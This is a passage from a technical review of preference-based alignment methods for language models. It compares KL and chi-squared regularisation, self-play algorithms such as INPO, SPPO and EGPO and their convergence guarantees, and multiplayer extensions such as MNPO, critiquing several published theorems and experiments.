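The definitions of the two duality gaps give a simple bound on this bias:

unpenalised gap ≤ regularised gap + 2β · log(1/p)

p is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response it can produce. A developer who wants the unpenalised equilibrium could reduce β as the dataset grows, but the factor of 1/β³ then grows quickly. The two terms balance best when β is proportional to n^(−1/4), and the total error then falls only as n^(−1/4). Halving the error takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for a method with a 1/√n guarantee for the unpenalised game. For a language model, p is also so small that the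 bias term is not very informative.

Developers may want the regularised policy itself, in which case the bias is not an error. But β then partly defines the target, so developers cannot set it just to get a better statistical bound.

### Self-play and games with several steps

Solving the estimated game exactly is expensive, so *Beyond Pessimism* also analyses a self-play algorithm. Both players start from the reference policy. In each round, a player calculates the estimated win rate of every response against the opponent's current policy, then updates its own policy as follows:

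new log-probability = (1 − w) · old log-probability + w · (reference log-probability + win rate / β)

The new probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. The expression in brackets describes the best response to the opponent, so w sets how far the policy moves toward that response. In round t, w is 2/(t + 1), which gives 1 in the first round, 2/3 in the second and 1/2 in the third.

The policy can overshoot the equilibrium in early rounds. In the worked cycle at β = 0.1, it answers C 80% of the time after one round, B 76% after three and A 88% after five. It moves less in later rounds and approaches the equilibrium.

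After T rounds, the duality gap exceeds that of the exact solution by at most 24/(β√(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this worst-case bound guarantees an extra error of at most 0.05 only after about 23 million rounds. The rounds need no new labels, since the players keep using the same estimated payoffs. The bound applies to the final policy, whereas many older results for self-play apply only to an average over all rounds, which would be awkward to deploy if each round produced a separate language model.

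*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games with H steps, such as conversations with several turns. The algorithm starts at the last step, estimates the value of each pair of actions by least squares, solves the regularised game there, and uses the result to estimate values one step earlier. The stated bound is proportional to (H⁵/β + H⁹/β³)/n. Unlike the single-step theorem, however, the multi-step theorem requires 1/β + log(1/α) to be at most 1/(4H²), where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. If the reference policy ever randomises, α is at most 1/2 and log(1/α) is at least 0.69, while 1/(4H²) is never more than 0.25. As printed, the condition therefore rules out every reference policy that randomises, and it needs to be corrected before the multi-step result can apply to language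 models.

### The argument that KL is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty does not adequately protect an offline learner from over-optimisation. They start with a reward model trained on responses from the reference policy and ask how large its errors could be on responses from a new policy π. The average error can grow by a factor of at most √C(π), where

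C(π) = the average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over responses y from π

This average is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant shift and scale. A chi-squared penalty therefore rises with the error that the new policy might exploit, while a KL penalty rises much more slowly.

Suppose a policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand samples. The KL divergence is about 2.8, and the reward model's average error could be up to 16 times larger than on the reference policy's responses. If the reference policy produces the response once in a million samples, the KL divergence rises only to 6.2, but the error could be up to 500 times larger.

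The same difference appears in a preference game. Suppose the reference policy gives a sensible answer 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time. Only 20% of annotators prefer the odd answer, but it won the single logged comparison, so the learner estimates that 100% prefer it. The table shows how often the learned equilibrium policy gives the odd answer.

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
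|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 6% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

If rewards span a range R, the KL penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of about e^(R/β), while the chi-squared penalty allows a factor of only about 1 + R/β. The chi-squared penalty is therefore stronger at the same β, so the table does not show that it gives a better trade-off between avoiding errors and learning from the data.

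Huang and colleagues address that trade-off with χPO, a variant of DPO. DPO's loss uses the logarithm of π/π_ref, and χPO adds the ratio itself, which amounts to using both penalties. Assuming Bradley-Terry preferences, they prove that with a suitable β the learned policy's average reward is at most about √(C/n) below that of any chosen policy, where C is the chosen policy's C(π). The data need not cover the other policies the learner might consider. The best β depends on C, which developers do not know, and a standard choice that does not depend on C gives the weaker bound C/√n.

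An example with four responses illustrates the weakness of the KL penalty. The reference policy gives a0, a safe response with reward 0.5, half the time. It gives a1 and a2 with probability 1/(2n) each and a3 the rest of the time. The true rewards are 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 and a3. The learner also considers a second possibility, in which a1 and a2 swap rewards. With substantial probability, neither a1 nor a2 appears in the n logged comparisons, in which case the learner cannot tell the two possibilities apart and may choose the wrong one.

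With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO then gives a2 96% of the time and loses 0.48 in average reward compared with always giving a0. A stronger penalty fixes this example. The loss falls to about 0.03 at β = 0.145, although it rises again to 0.19 at β = 1. The broader claim, that no β gives DPO a guarantee comparable to χPO's, relies on a more complex construction in the paper's appendix.

Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline, and the table gives the average win rates over three training runs.

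| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which uses standard settings for DPO, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO tolerates long training and a small β much better than DPO does. The experiment supports the claim that KL gives weak protection when β is small, but it does not show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO. It also uses a small model and does not test a method that computes a Nash equilibrium.

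### Do the two sides conflict?

Huang and colleagues also study general preferences, which may form cycles. They first extend Cui and Du's result that covering the equilibrium is not enough. Cui and Du's examples do not satisfy P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1, so Huang and colleagues construct two preference functions that do. In both games, the reference policy covers an equilibrium policy well, since the equilibrium policy never gives a response more than twice the probability that the reference policy gives it. Yet for any algorithm and any amount of data, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the games, on a scale where payoffs run from −1 to 1. Changing the penalty therefore cannot solve the problem.

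χPO also has a self-play version for general preferences. Like *Beyond Pessimism*, it fits the preference function by plain least squares and does not subtract an uncertainty penalty from the estimates. Unlike that paper, it combines chi-squared and KL penalties and aims for the unpenalised equilibrium. Its duality gap falls as 1/√n under a form of unilateral coverage.

A more flexible version of the bound allows the data to leave some deviations uncovered, as long as a well-covered policy does nearly as well against the learned policy as the best possible rival does. But developers cannot check this from the logged data either, because they would need to know how well the uncovered rivals perform.

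The results differ in both their targets and their coverage conditions.

| Problem and penalty | Target | What the data must cover | Error falls as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, KL, no explicit pessimism | Regularised equilibrium | All deviations from the equilibrium | 1/n |
| Game, chi-squared and KL | Unpenalised equilibrium | A nearly best rival to the learned policy | 1/√n |
| One player, KL, explicit pessimism | KL-regularised optimum | The optimal policy | 1/n |
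| One player, chi-squared and KL | Highest reward | The policy used for comparison | 1/√n |
| One player, chi-squared, no explicit pessimism | Chi-squared-regularised optimum | No separate condition | 1/n |

The third and fifth rows, both from Zhao and colleagues, help explain why the two sides are compatible. Earlier proofs of the 1/n rate for one player under a KL penalty did not use pessimism, but they needed data that covered every policy. Zhao and colleagues need data that covers only the optimal policy, because they lower the estimated reward of poorly covered responses.

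This is because the loss depends on errors under a policy between the optimal one and the learned one. Without pessimism, that policy may favour responses whose rewards the learner has greatly overestimated, so the data must also cover those responses. Pessimistic estimates err only on the low side, and the larger the error, the less the learned policy favours the response. The average squared error is then largest under the optimal policy, so the data need to cover only that policy.

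Unilateral coverage requires data on every response to the equilibrium policy, including the bad responses that pessimism would otherwise guard against. *Beyond Pessimism* can omit explicit caution because of this strong coverage condition as well as the KL penalty. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* extends the approach to many players, but measures coverage against opponents who use their reference policies.

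The chi-squared result in the last row still relies on some data coverage, because the theorem's data come from the reference policy and the penalty keeps both the target and the learned policy close to it. The target is easier to learn partly because it is more conservative. Simulations by Zhao and colleagues with two possible actions showed the same pattern. The error fell roughly as 1/n under both penalties, but it depended on coverage only under KL.

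Huang and colleagues' concerns fit current practice with language models more closely. Preference datasets are unlikely to cover every deviation, and developers often use a small β, which weakens both the KL penalty's protection and the 1/n guarantee. This does not settle which penalty works better in training. Tang and colleagues got better results there from reverse KL, possibly because they capped the large probability ratios that a chi-squared penalty is meant to control.

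## How is a language model trained toward the equilibrium?

The statistical results above treat solving the estimated game as a single step. With three responses, a computer can solve the fixed-point formula almost instantly:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / β)

Nobody can compute the right-hand side for a language model, because turning it into probabilities requires dividing by its sum over every possible text. Each term in that sum contains a win rate averaged over everything the opponent might write. The model also doesn't store a separate probability for each text. Developers can only adjust its parameters, and each adjustment changes the probabilities of many texts.

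During training, the model generates responses, a judge compares them, and an update makes the preferred ones more likely. Because both players share the same equilibrium policy, self-play needs only one model.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues train the model against an opponent that lies between the current policy π_t and the reference policy. If η is the step size, the opponent in round t is

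m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities. If ηβ is 1/4, a response with probability 0.16 under the current policy and 0.01 under the reference gets 0.08 before rescaling. The next policy then favours responses that beat this opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t))

"MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of methods in which each step trades off improvement against the distance moved. Here the distance is the KL divergence from m_t.

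Each round reduces the bound on the KL divergence from the regularised Nash policy by a fraction ηβ but adds an error of up to 2η², so the step size η has to shrink over time. With η = 2/(β(t + 2)) at round t, the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds.

For a neural network, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient. The current policy writes y, the opponent writes y', and the parameters move in the direction

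∇ log π(y | x) · [P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Training makes y more likely when the term in brackets is positive and less likely when it is negative. Subtracting 1/2 reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

Sampling whole responses from the mixture would again require a sum over all texts. In practice, the two models' predictions are mixed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives a different distribution that the theorem doesn't cover. The mixture weight can also be chosen freely. A weight of 0 on the reference gives pure self-play, and a weight of 1 trains a best response to the reference. Weights between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best in the summarisation tests.

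### Deriving the INPO loss

INPO, the method from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoids the mixture opponent by having the model play itself. It also replaces the policy gradient with a regression on labelled pairs. The derivation starts from a mirror-descent update:

maximise over π: E[P(y ≻ π_t) − β · log(π_t(y) / π_ref(y))] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

The average is over responses y from π. The first part favours responses that beat the current policy, with a deduction for those the current policy already gives much more often than the reference does. The second part limits the size of the step. The solution is

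π_{t+1}(y) = m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

Here m_t is the same geometric mixture as in Nash-MD, and Z is the sum over all texts that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The only change from Nash-MD is that the win rate is against π_t instead of m_t.

Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another removes Z:

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_{t+1}(y')) − log(m_t(y) / m_t(y')) = η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)]

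A language model can calculate the log-probability of any text, so the left-hand side, written h(y, y'), is easy to compute for a candidate policy π. If η is 2, and y beats 70% of the current policy's responses while y' beats 40%, then h should be 0.6, which makes the odds of y over y' about 1.8 times what they are under the mixture.

Training could minimise the squared difference between h and this target, but it would need both win rates. INPO uses only the label on the pair:

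(h(y⁺, y⁻) − η/2)²

This works because regression fits averages. In each pair, the winner scores +1/2 and the loser −1/2. If y's opponents are random samples from π_t, y's average score is P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2, which contains the win rate used in the target. The paper proves that the two losses differ only by a constant, so they have the same solution.

The main experiments used a step size η of 200 and a β of about 0.0017, so ηβ was 1/3. The target η/2 was therefore 100. This would be a huge change in log-odds for a single word, but spread over two responses of 300 tokens each, it is only about 0.17 per token.

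### If the pairs come from another policy

The shortcut fails if the responses don't come from the current policy. If developers draw both responses from another policy μ, y's average score becomes P(y ≻ μ) − 1/2, so the update improves the model against μ.

If developers reuse one dataset of responses from the reference policy in every round, the training loss can look normal throughout, but the updates lead to the best response to the reference policy, which is also IPO's target on such data. In the earlier cycle example with β = 0.1, a rival that always answers B beats this policy in about 80% of comparisons.

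The version of the loss that uses win rates doesn't have this problem. Its solution is the same whichever policy the pairs come from, as long as that policy covers all the responses and the win rates are against the current policy, π_t. Developers could therefore use logged responses and have a model compare each one with fresh samples from π_t, though this would take many more comparisons.

INPO's own experiments also depart from the sampling rule. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons picks the best and the worst, and training uses only those two. If the judge ranks responses consistently, a response that beats 60% of the policy's output would win about 94% of the training pairs in which it appears. Its average score in those pairs doesn't measure its win rate against the policy, so the theorem does not cover this procedure.

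### How DPO, IPO and SPPO are related

Let u be a response's log-probability under the policy being trained minus its log-probability under a baseline policy, with u⁺ for the winner of a pair and u⁻ for the loser. The main losses look very similar in this notation.

| Method | Baseline | Loss for one labelled pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reference policy | −log σ(β · (u⁺ − u⁻)) |
| IPO | Reference policy | (u⁺ − u⁻ − 1/(2β))² |
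| INPO | Mixture m_t | (u⁺ − u⁻ − η/2)² |
| SPPO | Current policy | (u⁺ − η/2)² + (u⁻ + η/2)² |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, while IPO's and INPO's losses are lowest at a fixed gap. If η = 1/β, the mixture m_t becomes the reference policy and INPO's loss becomes identical to IPO's. INPO then differs only in drawing new responses from the current policy in each round.

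The online version of IPO also does this. Tiapkin and colleagues show that its gradient on each sampled pair matches that of a self-play policy gradient, apart from a constant factor and a cap on extreme values. Regression and policy gradients therefore differ mainly when developers take many steps on one batch of responses, and the responses become outdated as the policy changes.

SPPO comes from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. It has no penalty toward a fixed reference, so it targets the unpenalised equilibrium:

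π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z

SPPO replaces log Z with η/2 instead of cancelling Z. This is exact only when every response wins half the time. SPPO then fits each response separately, moving its log-probability by η(p − ½), where p is its estimated win rate. The table shows the case with only one labelled pair.

Wu and colleagues argue that a loss based on the gap alone can let the winner's probability fall, as long as the loser's falls further. SPPO prevents this by giving each response its own target, but it needs an estimate of each response's win rate. Comparing eight responses with one another takes 28 comparisons, while INPO's tournament takes eleven. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating one response's win rate reliably to within 0.1 takes more than 100 comparisons (*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*).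 A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the target according to how similar in meaning the winner and loser are.

### Why self-play can cycle

Suppose again that annotators always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The table shows SPPO's exact update with no KL penalty toward the reference and a step size of 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 85% |
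| After 6 updates | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 93% |
| After 13 updates | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 97% |
| After 20 updates | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 97% |
| Average of the first 20 policies | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 54% |

The policy keeps chasing the answer that beats its current favourite, and after 20 updates it is easier to beat than at the start. Smaller steps slow this down but don't reverse it. When the equilibrium mixes all the responses, each update changes the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy by

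log E[exp(η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))]

where the average is over responses from π_t. The policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself, so the exponent averages zero. Because the exponential curves upward, the whole expression can't be negative, and the divergence never shrinks.

The average policy does much better because the moves toward A, B and C partly cancel. SPPO's guarantee applies to this average, whose duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. An average of many language models is awkward to deploy, so developers use the last one. They therefore need last-iterate convergence, a guarantee that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

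### Making the last policy converge

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference can damp the cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that mirror descent on the regularised game converges linearly, meaning the KL divergence shrinks by at least a constant fraction per update. The step size η can be at most β/(β² + 0.5), where β is the weight of the penalty, and each update multiplies the bound on the divergence by 1 − ηβ/2. At the largest allowed step size, halving the bound takes about 70 updates when β = 0.1 and about 77,000 when β = 0.003.

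INPO has a different guarantee, which allows much larger early steps. Its final policy's divergence falls as 1/T, provided the log-ratio between each policy and the reference stays bounded. However, with the β in its main experiments and three rounds of training, the bound on the divergence is nearly three million, so it gives almost no information about those models. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) add in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that nobody has verified the log-ratio assumption.

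The original convergence proof for **COMAL**, which resets its reference policy after each regularised game, assumed exact solutions to those games. The paper's 2026 version proves that the last policy converges to an unpenalised equilibrium even when each game is solved approximately, provided each stage makes enough progress, but the proof doesn't give a convergence rate. Alternatively, solving a single regularised game with β proportional to a target error ε gives a duality gap of about ε after roughly 1/ε² updates.

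**EGPO** uses the extragradient method, which looks one step ahead:

1. From π_t, take a trial step using win rates against π_t.
2. Return to π_t and take the real step using win rates against the trial policy.

The second step responds to the opponent's anticipated next policy, which counteracts overshooting. In the example above, with the same starting policy and step size and still no penalty, each answer has a probability between 0.29 and 0.39 after 20 extragradient rounds. The best rival then wins about 54% of comparisons, compared with 97% under the simple update.

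With a penalty, the error shrinks in proportion to (1 − ηβ)^T. In the unpenalised game, the method reaches a duality gap of ε after about 1/ε updates. Noise in the estimated win rates leaves an error proportional to 1/(ηβ²), which can be large when β is small.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that errors can build up between rounds in methods such as INPO, which define each new policy as the exact solution of a regression that developers solve only approximately. EGPO instead takes single gradient steps on a form of the online IPO loss. But Tiapkin and colleagues object that this loss needs responses drawn uniformly from all possible texts, which is impractical because nearly all of them would be gibberish.

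ONPO, the method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose, uses optimistic mirror descent, a form of look-ahead that takes less computation. It predicts the next win rates from those of the previous round, so it needs only one batch of responses per round. This improves the bound on the average policy's unpenalised duality gap from 4√D/√T to 4√D/T, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. The theorem doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one ONPO returns. Munos and colleagues cite earlier work that proves last-iterate convergence for a closely related optimistic method.

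The second penalty in **Nash Prox** pulls the policy toward a recent copy of itself and comes from the proximal-point method. Tiapkin and colleagues study policies whose parameters affect many responses at once, whereas most of the other proofs assume that each response's probability can change separately. In simple self-play, every update also changes the opponent, and so changes the best response that the policy is trying to reach. Their proof for simple self-play therefore needs a large enough β. Solving a series of games with the extra penalty removes this requirement. The proof still needs conditions that hold for simple tables of probabilities and some other models, but nobody has established them for large language models.

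The table summarises the guarantees. For the unpenalised game, it gives the approximate number of updates needed to reach a duality gap of ε.

| Method | Regularised equilibrium | Unpenalised equilibrium | Policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | KL divergence falls as 1/T | No guarantee | Last |
| SPPO | No guarantee | 1/ε² | Average |
| INPO | KL divergence falls as 1/T | No guarantee | Last |
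| COMAL | Linear rate for each game | Converges; 1/ε² with a small fixed β | Last |
| EGPO | Linear rate | 1/ε | Last |
| ONPO | No guarantee | 1/ε | Average |
| Proximal point | Converges with high probability | No guarantee | Last |

These rates are measured in updates and mostly assume exact win rates. They don't include the human comparisons needed to learn the preference function.

### How offline each method is

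In their original forms, DPO and IPO are strictly offline because they train only on logged responses and labels, but neither computes an equilibrium. All the Nash methods above train on newly generated responses, and in most of the experiments a frozen model scores those responses.

| Method | Source of responses | Judge during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and IPO | Fixed dataset | Logged labels |
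| Nash-MD | Current policy and mixture | Frozen preference model |
| SPPO | Current policy, each round | Frozen preference model |
| INPO | Current policy, each round | Frozen reward or preference model |
| ONPO | Current policy, each round | Frozen preference model |
| COMAL | Current policy, each round | Frozen average of two reward models |

EGPO and Nash Prox also use fresh responses, and their theorems assume a preference function that the learner can query at any time. So they are online if people answer the queries, but not if a frozen model does.

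With a frozen judge, training can at best reach the equilibrium of the judge's preferences. A single reward model with Bradley-Terry probabilities cannot produce cyclic preferences, so experiments that use one don't test the main reason for seeking a Nash equilibrium. COMAL's judge averages the preference probabilities from two reward models, and a single reward model cannot always reproduce that average.

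### Responses that self-play rarely tries

In self-play, the model learns only about responses that its current policy produces. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail badly when β is small.

Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent response once in ten billion samples, and annotators always prefer it to the alternatives. At β = 0.01, the regularised equilibrium multiplies that response's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the equilibrium policy almost always gives it. But self-play may never sample the response, and then training would include no comparisons showing that annotators prefer it.

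Nan and colleagues construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO's duality gap stays above a fixed constant as long as fewer than about δ · e^(1/(4β)) / 4 pairs have been sampled in total. At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 900 million pairs. At β = 0.1, the formula gives less than one pair, so the result is vacuous. The game is also a worst case, since a neural network that learns from similar responses may start to produce a good response without having sampled it before.

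Their algorithm, ENPO, adds a second policy, the explorer, whose job is to find useful responses. Each round has three steps:

1. **Collect data.** An earlier policy and the explorer each write responses, and the judge compares them with samples from the current policy.
2. **Update the policy.** The algorithm minimises a loss like INPO's, plus a term that keeps the policy likely to produce its own recent responses. This stabilises the update.
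3. **Choose a new explorer.** The algorithm looks for a policy whose responses would best distinguish the current policy from alternatives that fit the existing data about equally well.

The first step estimates win rates against the current policy directly, which is why the explorer's responses don't cause the sampling problem described earlier.

ENPO's regret, its total shortfall over T rounds, grows roughly as √T, without the exponential dependence on 1/β. However, the number of samples per round grows as the cube of the round number, so round 100 needs on the order of a million samples. The variant BENPO reduces the growth in regret to log T, but it has to solve a full minimax problem in each round, which iterative methods were designed to avoid.

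For language models, Nan and colleagues use a simpler version, DENPO, which trains an approximate adversary alongside the policy. When they increased the step size eightfold in tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, INPO scored below its starting model, while DENPO stayed above it. DENPO adds both the stabilising term and the adversary, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from exploration.

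The judge in these tests was a frozen reward model. Its errors matter more with exploration, because exploration favours unusual responses, and a judge trained on ordinary ones is likely to be least reliable there. ENPO's guarantee doesn't cover this risk, because it assumes that the judge's answers come from the true preference function.

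## What changes when the model faces a population of opponents?

Self-play trains a model against its own latest version, and in a preference cycle the model can keep switching to whichever answer beats that version. One possible remedy is to train against several opponents at once. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, MNPO, in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (presented at ICLR 2026). They argue that a single opponent causes oscillation and narrow exploration, and represents too little of the variety in people's preferences.

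In the main version of MNPO, all players share one preference function. The population is made up of competing policies, so having more players adds no information about what people want. Another version gives each player its own preferences, which creates a general-sum game with different problems.

### The objective and the update

Suppose there are m players. Player i chooses a policy π_i to maximise

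average over the other players j of P(π_i ≻ π_j) − β · KL(π_i ‖ π_ref)

With two players, this is the regularised game from before, minus the opponent's penalty, which player i cannot affect anyway.

Wu and colleagues describe this average in words, but their formula for the objective uses the probability that one response beats all the opposing responses as a group. The two can differ a lot. If half of annotators prefer y to a but not to b, and the other half prefer y to b but not to a, then y wins half its comparisons on average but never beats both. MNPO's update uses the average:

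new π_i(y) ∝ G_i(y) · exp(η · W_i(y))

Here G_i(y) is the geometric mean of the opponents' current probabilities for y, and W_i(y) is y's average win rate against them.

The update contains no KL penalty toward the reference policy, although the objective does, and it starts from the opponents' policies instead of the player's own. If all players begin with the same policy, they therefore stay identical and follow SPPO's exact update, whatever the number of players. Players that begin with different policies soon become nearly identical. With three players and small steps, the difference between two players' log-odds roughly halves each round, because each new policy averages the other two, and the difference shrinks faster in larger populations.

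### The same equilibrium with more players

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, point out that the two-player Nash policy π* is also an equilibrium of the averaged game. If every opponent uses π*, a player's average win rate against them equals its win rate against π*, and its KL penalty is the same as in the two-player game. The player therefore faces the two-player problem, so its best response is π*.

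This argument works for any β, including zero. It also works in reverse, so a policy that all m players share at equilibrium must be a two-player Nash policy. In the worked cycle, for example, the shared equilibrium is the same with one opponent as with fifty.

Equilibria in which the players use different policies don't help much either. The KL penalty rules them out for the same reasons that it makes the two-player equilibrium unique. Without the penalty, they can exist because players may split probability between paraphrases differently. But each player can secure an average win rate of one half by playing the maximal lottery, and the players' win rates add up to m/2, so each gets exactly one half. Adding up their equilibrium conditions also shows that no response beats the average of their policies more than half the time, so that average is a maximal lottery too.

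Cai and Zheng conclude that solving the averaged game has no theoretical advantage over NLHF. They accept that MNPO did better in experiments with diverse opponents, but add that using different opponent models breaks the game's symmetry, so training no longer solves the original game. A population could still help optimisation by making training steadier.

### Testing the convergence claim

Wu and colleagues state that, for any number of players, the average of the policies from T rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/√T. They rely on no-regret learning, in which any shortfall in a player's average payoff, compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, shrinks toward zero over time.

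*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) explains that in general games, no-regret learning guarantees only that the players' joint record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by committing in advance to a different strategy. The players' choices may depend on one another, so taking each player's strategy separately need not give a Nash equilibrium.

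The averaged game avoids this problem because its payoffs come from separate two-player contests, and in each contest the two win rates add up to 1. Games built from pairwise contests are called polymatrix games. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) proves that when the players' payoffs in such a game always add up to zero, their marginal strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. Subtracting one half from every win rate makes the payoffs in MNPO's unpenalised game add up to zero, so this result applies. The convergence claim therefore holds for more than two players if they all start from the same policy. Each step then starts from the player's own policy, as the standard regret bound requires.

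The guarantee requires the game to have a pairwise structure as well as a constant sum, though Wu and colleagues attribute it to the constant-sum structure. Constant-sum games with three players can be as hard to solve as general-sum games with two, because the third player can absorb whatever the other two gain or lose. The pairwise structure would disappear if each player had to beat all the others at once, as in the printed objective.

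*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) stresses that the whole record of play converges, not the players' current strategies. The last policy can therefore still cycle, as it does under SPPO. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) extends last-iterate results to constant-sum polymatrix games, but its results are for optimistic methods, such as ONPO. The exact update has no KL penalty, so its average approaches the maximal lottery instead of the regularised Nash policy in MNPO's stated objective.

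### Past checkpoints in the loss

Training several language models together would be expensive, so the practical version, TD-MNPO, trains one model and uses its saved checkpoints as the population. With a squared error, the loss for a labelled pair is

(log[π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)] − Σ_j λ_j · log[π_{t−j}(y⁺) / π_{t−j}(y⁻)] − target)²

The sum runs over the current policy π_t and earlier checkpoints, each with weight λ_j. The target is how much more the new policy should favour the winner than the weighted checkpoints do. Wu and colleagues chose the weights in their experiments by trying several values.

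INPO's loss has the same form, with weight 1 − ηβ on the current policy and ηβ on the reference policy. Wu and colleagues count players by the number of models that appear in the loss, so they classify INPO as a three-player method, although it solves a two-player game. They also classify DPO as a two-player method with the reference policy as the opponent, although DPO does not compute an equilibrium.

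In TD-MNPO, the current policy generates both responses in each pair, and the older checkpoints generate none. The judge compares the two responses, so as in INPO, the comparison measures win rates against the current policy, however many checkpoints the loss contains. The paper's proof that pair labels can replace win rates also treats every opponent as a copy of the current policy.

In a further version, the opponents are other language models. Wu and colleagues show that this version corresponds to maximising a reward with a separate KL penalty for moving away from each of those models. The penalties therefore pull the policy toward its opponents, much as knowledge distillation trains one model to imitate others.

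The choice of target also matters. TD-MNPO can make the target proportional to the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores, so the update no longer uses a win rate. In that case, if the weights add up to 1 and none is on a fixed policy, repeated exact updates move the policy toward the highest-scoring response.

### Does a population steady training?

Past checkpoints can still slow the cycling. In the worked cycle, with a step size of 2 and a policy close to the equal mixture, SPPO's exact update increases the policy's distance from equilibrium, measured in log-probabilities, by about 15% per round. If the update starts from an equal blend of the current and previous policies, the distance grows by only about 3% per round. Putting enough weight on a policy that never changes would move the policy toward equilibrium instead, but INPO's KL penalty already does this.

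In MNPO's own test, the AlpacaEval score rose from 54.3% with two players to 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. The gain is consistent with steadier training, but a single reward model supplied the preferences, so the result doesn't show that the population of opponents helped with preference cycles.

Other methods use past versions as opponents. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) trains game-playing agents against a pool of saved policies. At the start of each episode, it selects the latest checkpoint with a fixed probability and otherwise picks an earlier one at random. The idea comes from fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player responds to the average of its opponent's past strategies. This average changes more slowly than the latest policy.

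A pool can also make training less useful, because older opponents are often weaker. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents trained against the current policy outperformed agents trained against past checkpoints in all three comparisons. The difference was 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 3.7 to 6.1 with another. The results suggest that an agent learns more from opponents that improve along with it than from a broader but weaker pool.

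The closest evidence from language models comes from a method that learns from human-written answers instead of preferences. It trains the model to favour those answers over its own, so the training signal fades as the model's answers become more like them. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) adds a comparison between the model's current answers and those of its initial version. The initial answers don't change, so this comparison stays informative and makes training more stable. This result supports keeping an old version for comparison, but it doesn't show that a larger population would help.

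### A game against the best of k responses

Cai and Zheng propose a multiplayer game in which the extra players change the equilibrium. In their setting, a model writes k responses to each prompt and a user picks a favourite. The model succeeds if the user likes at least one of its responses as much as a rival's single response.

Sampling k responses from an unpenalised Nash policy may not help at all. If a bare majority of users prefers y1 to y2, all k samples are y1, and the remaining users still prefer a rival that answers y2.

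The new game has k + 1 players, and each writes one response. A player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers its response to all k of the others. Under MNPO's average, a response gets credit for beating each opponent even if a different group of users prefers it each time, but in this game it earns nothing unless some user prefers it to all of them.

Cai and Zheng prove that if every player uses the same equilibrium policy π*, then k independent samples from π* succeed with probability at least k/(k + 1) against any rival. The proof is short:

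1. **A shared equilibrium exists.** The players are interchangeable, and each player's payoff is linear in its own policy. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy.
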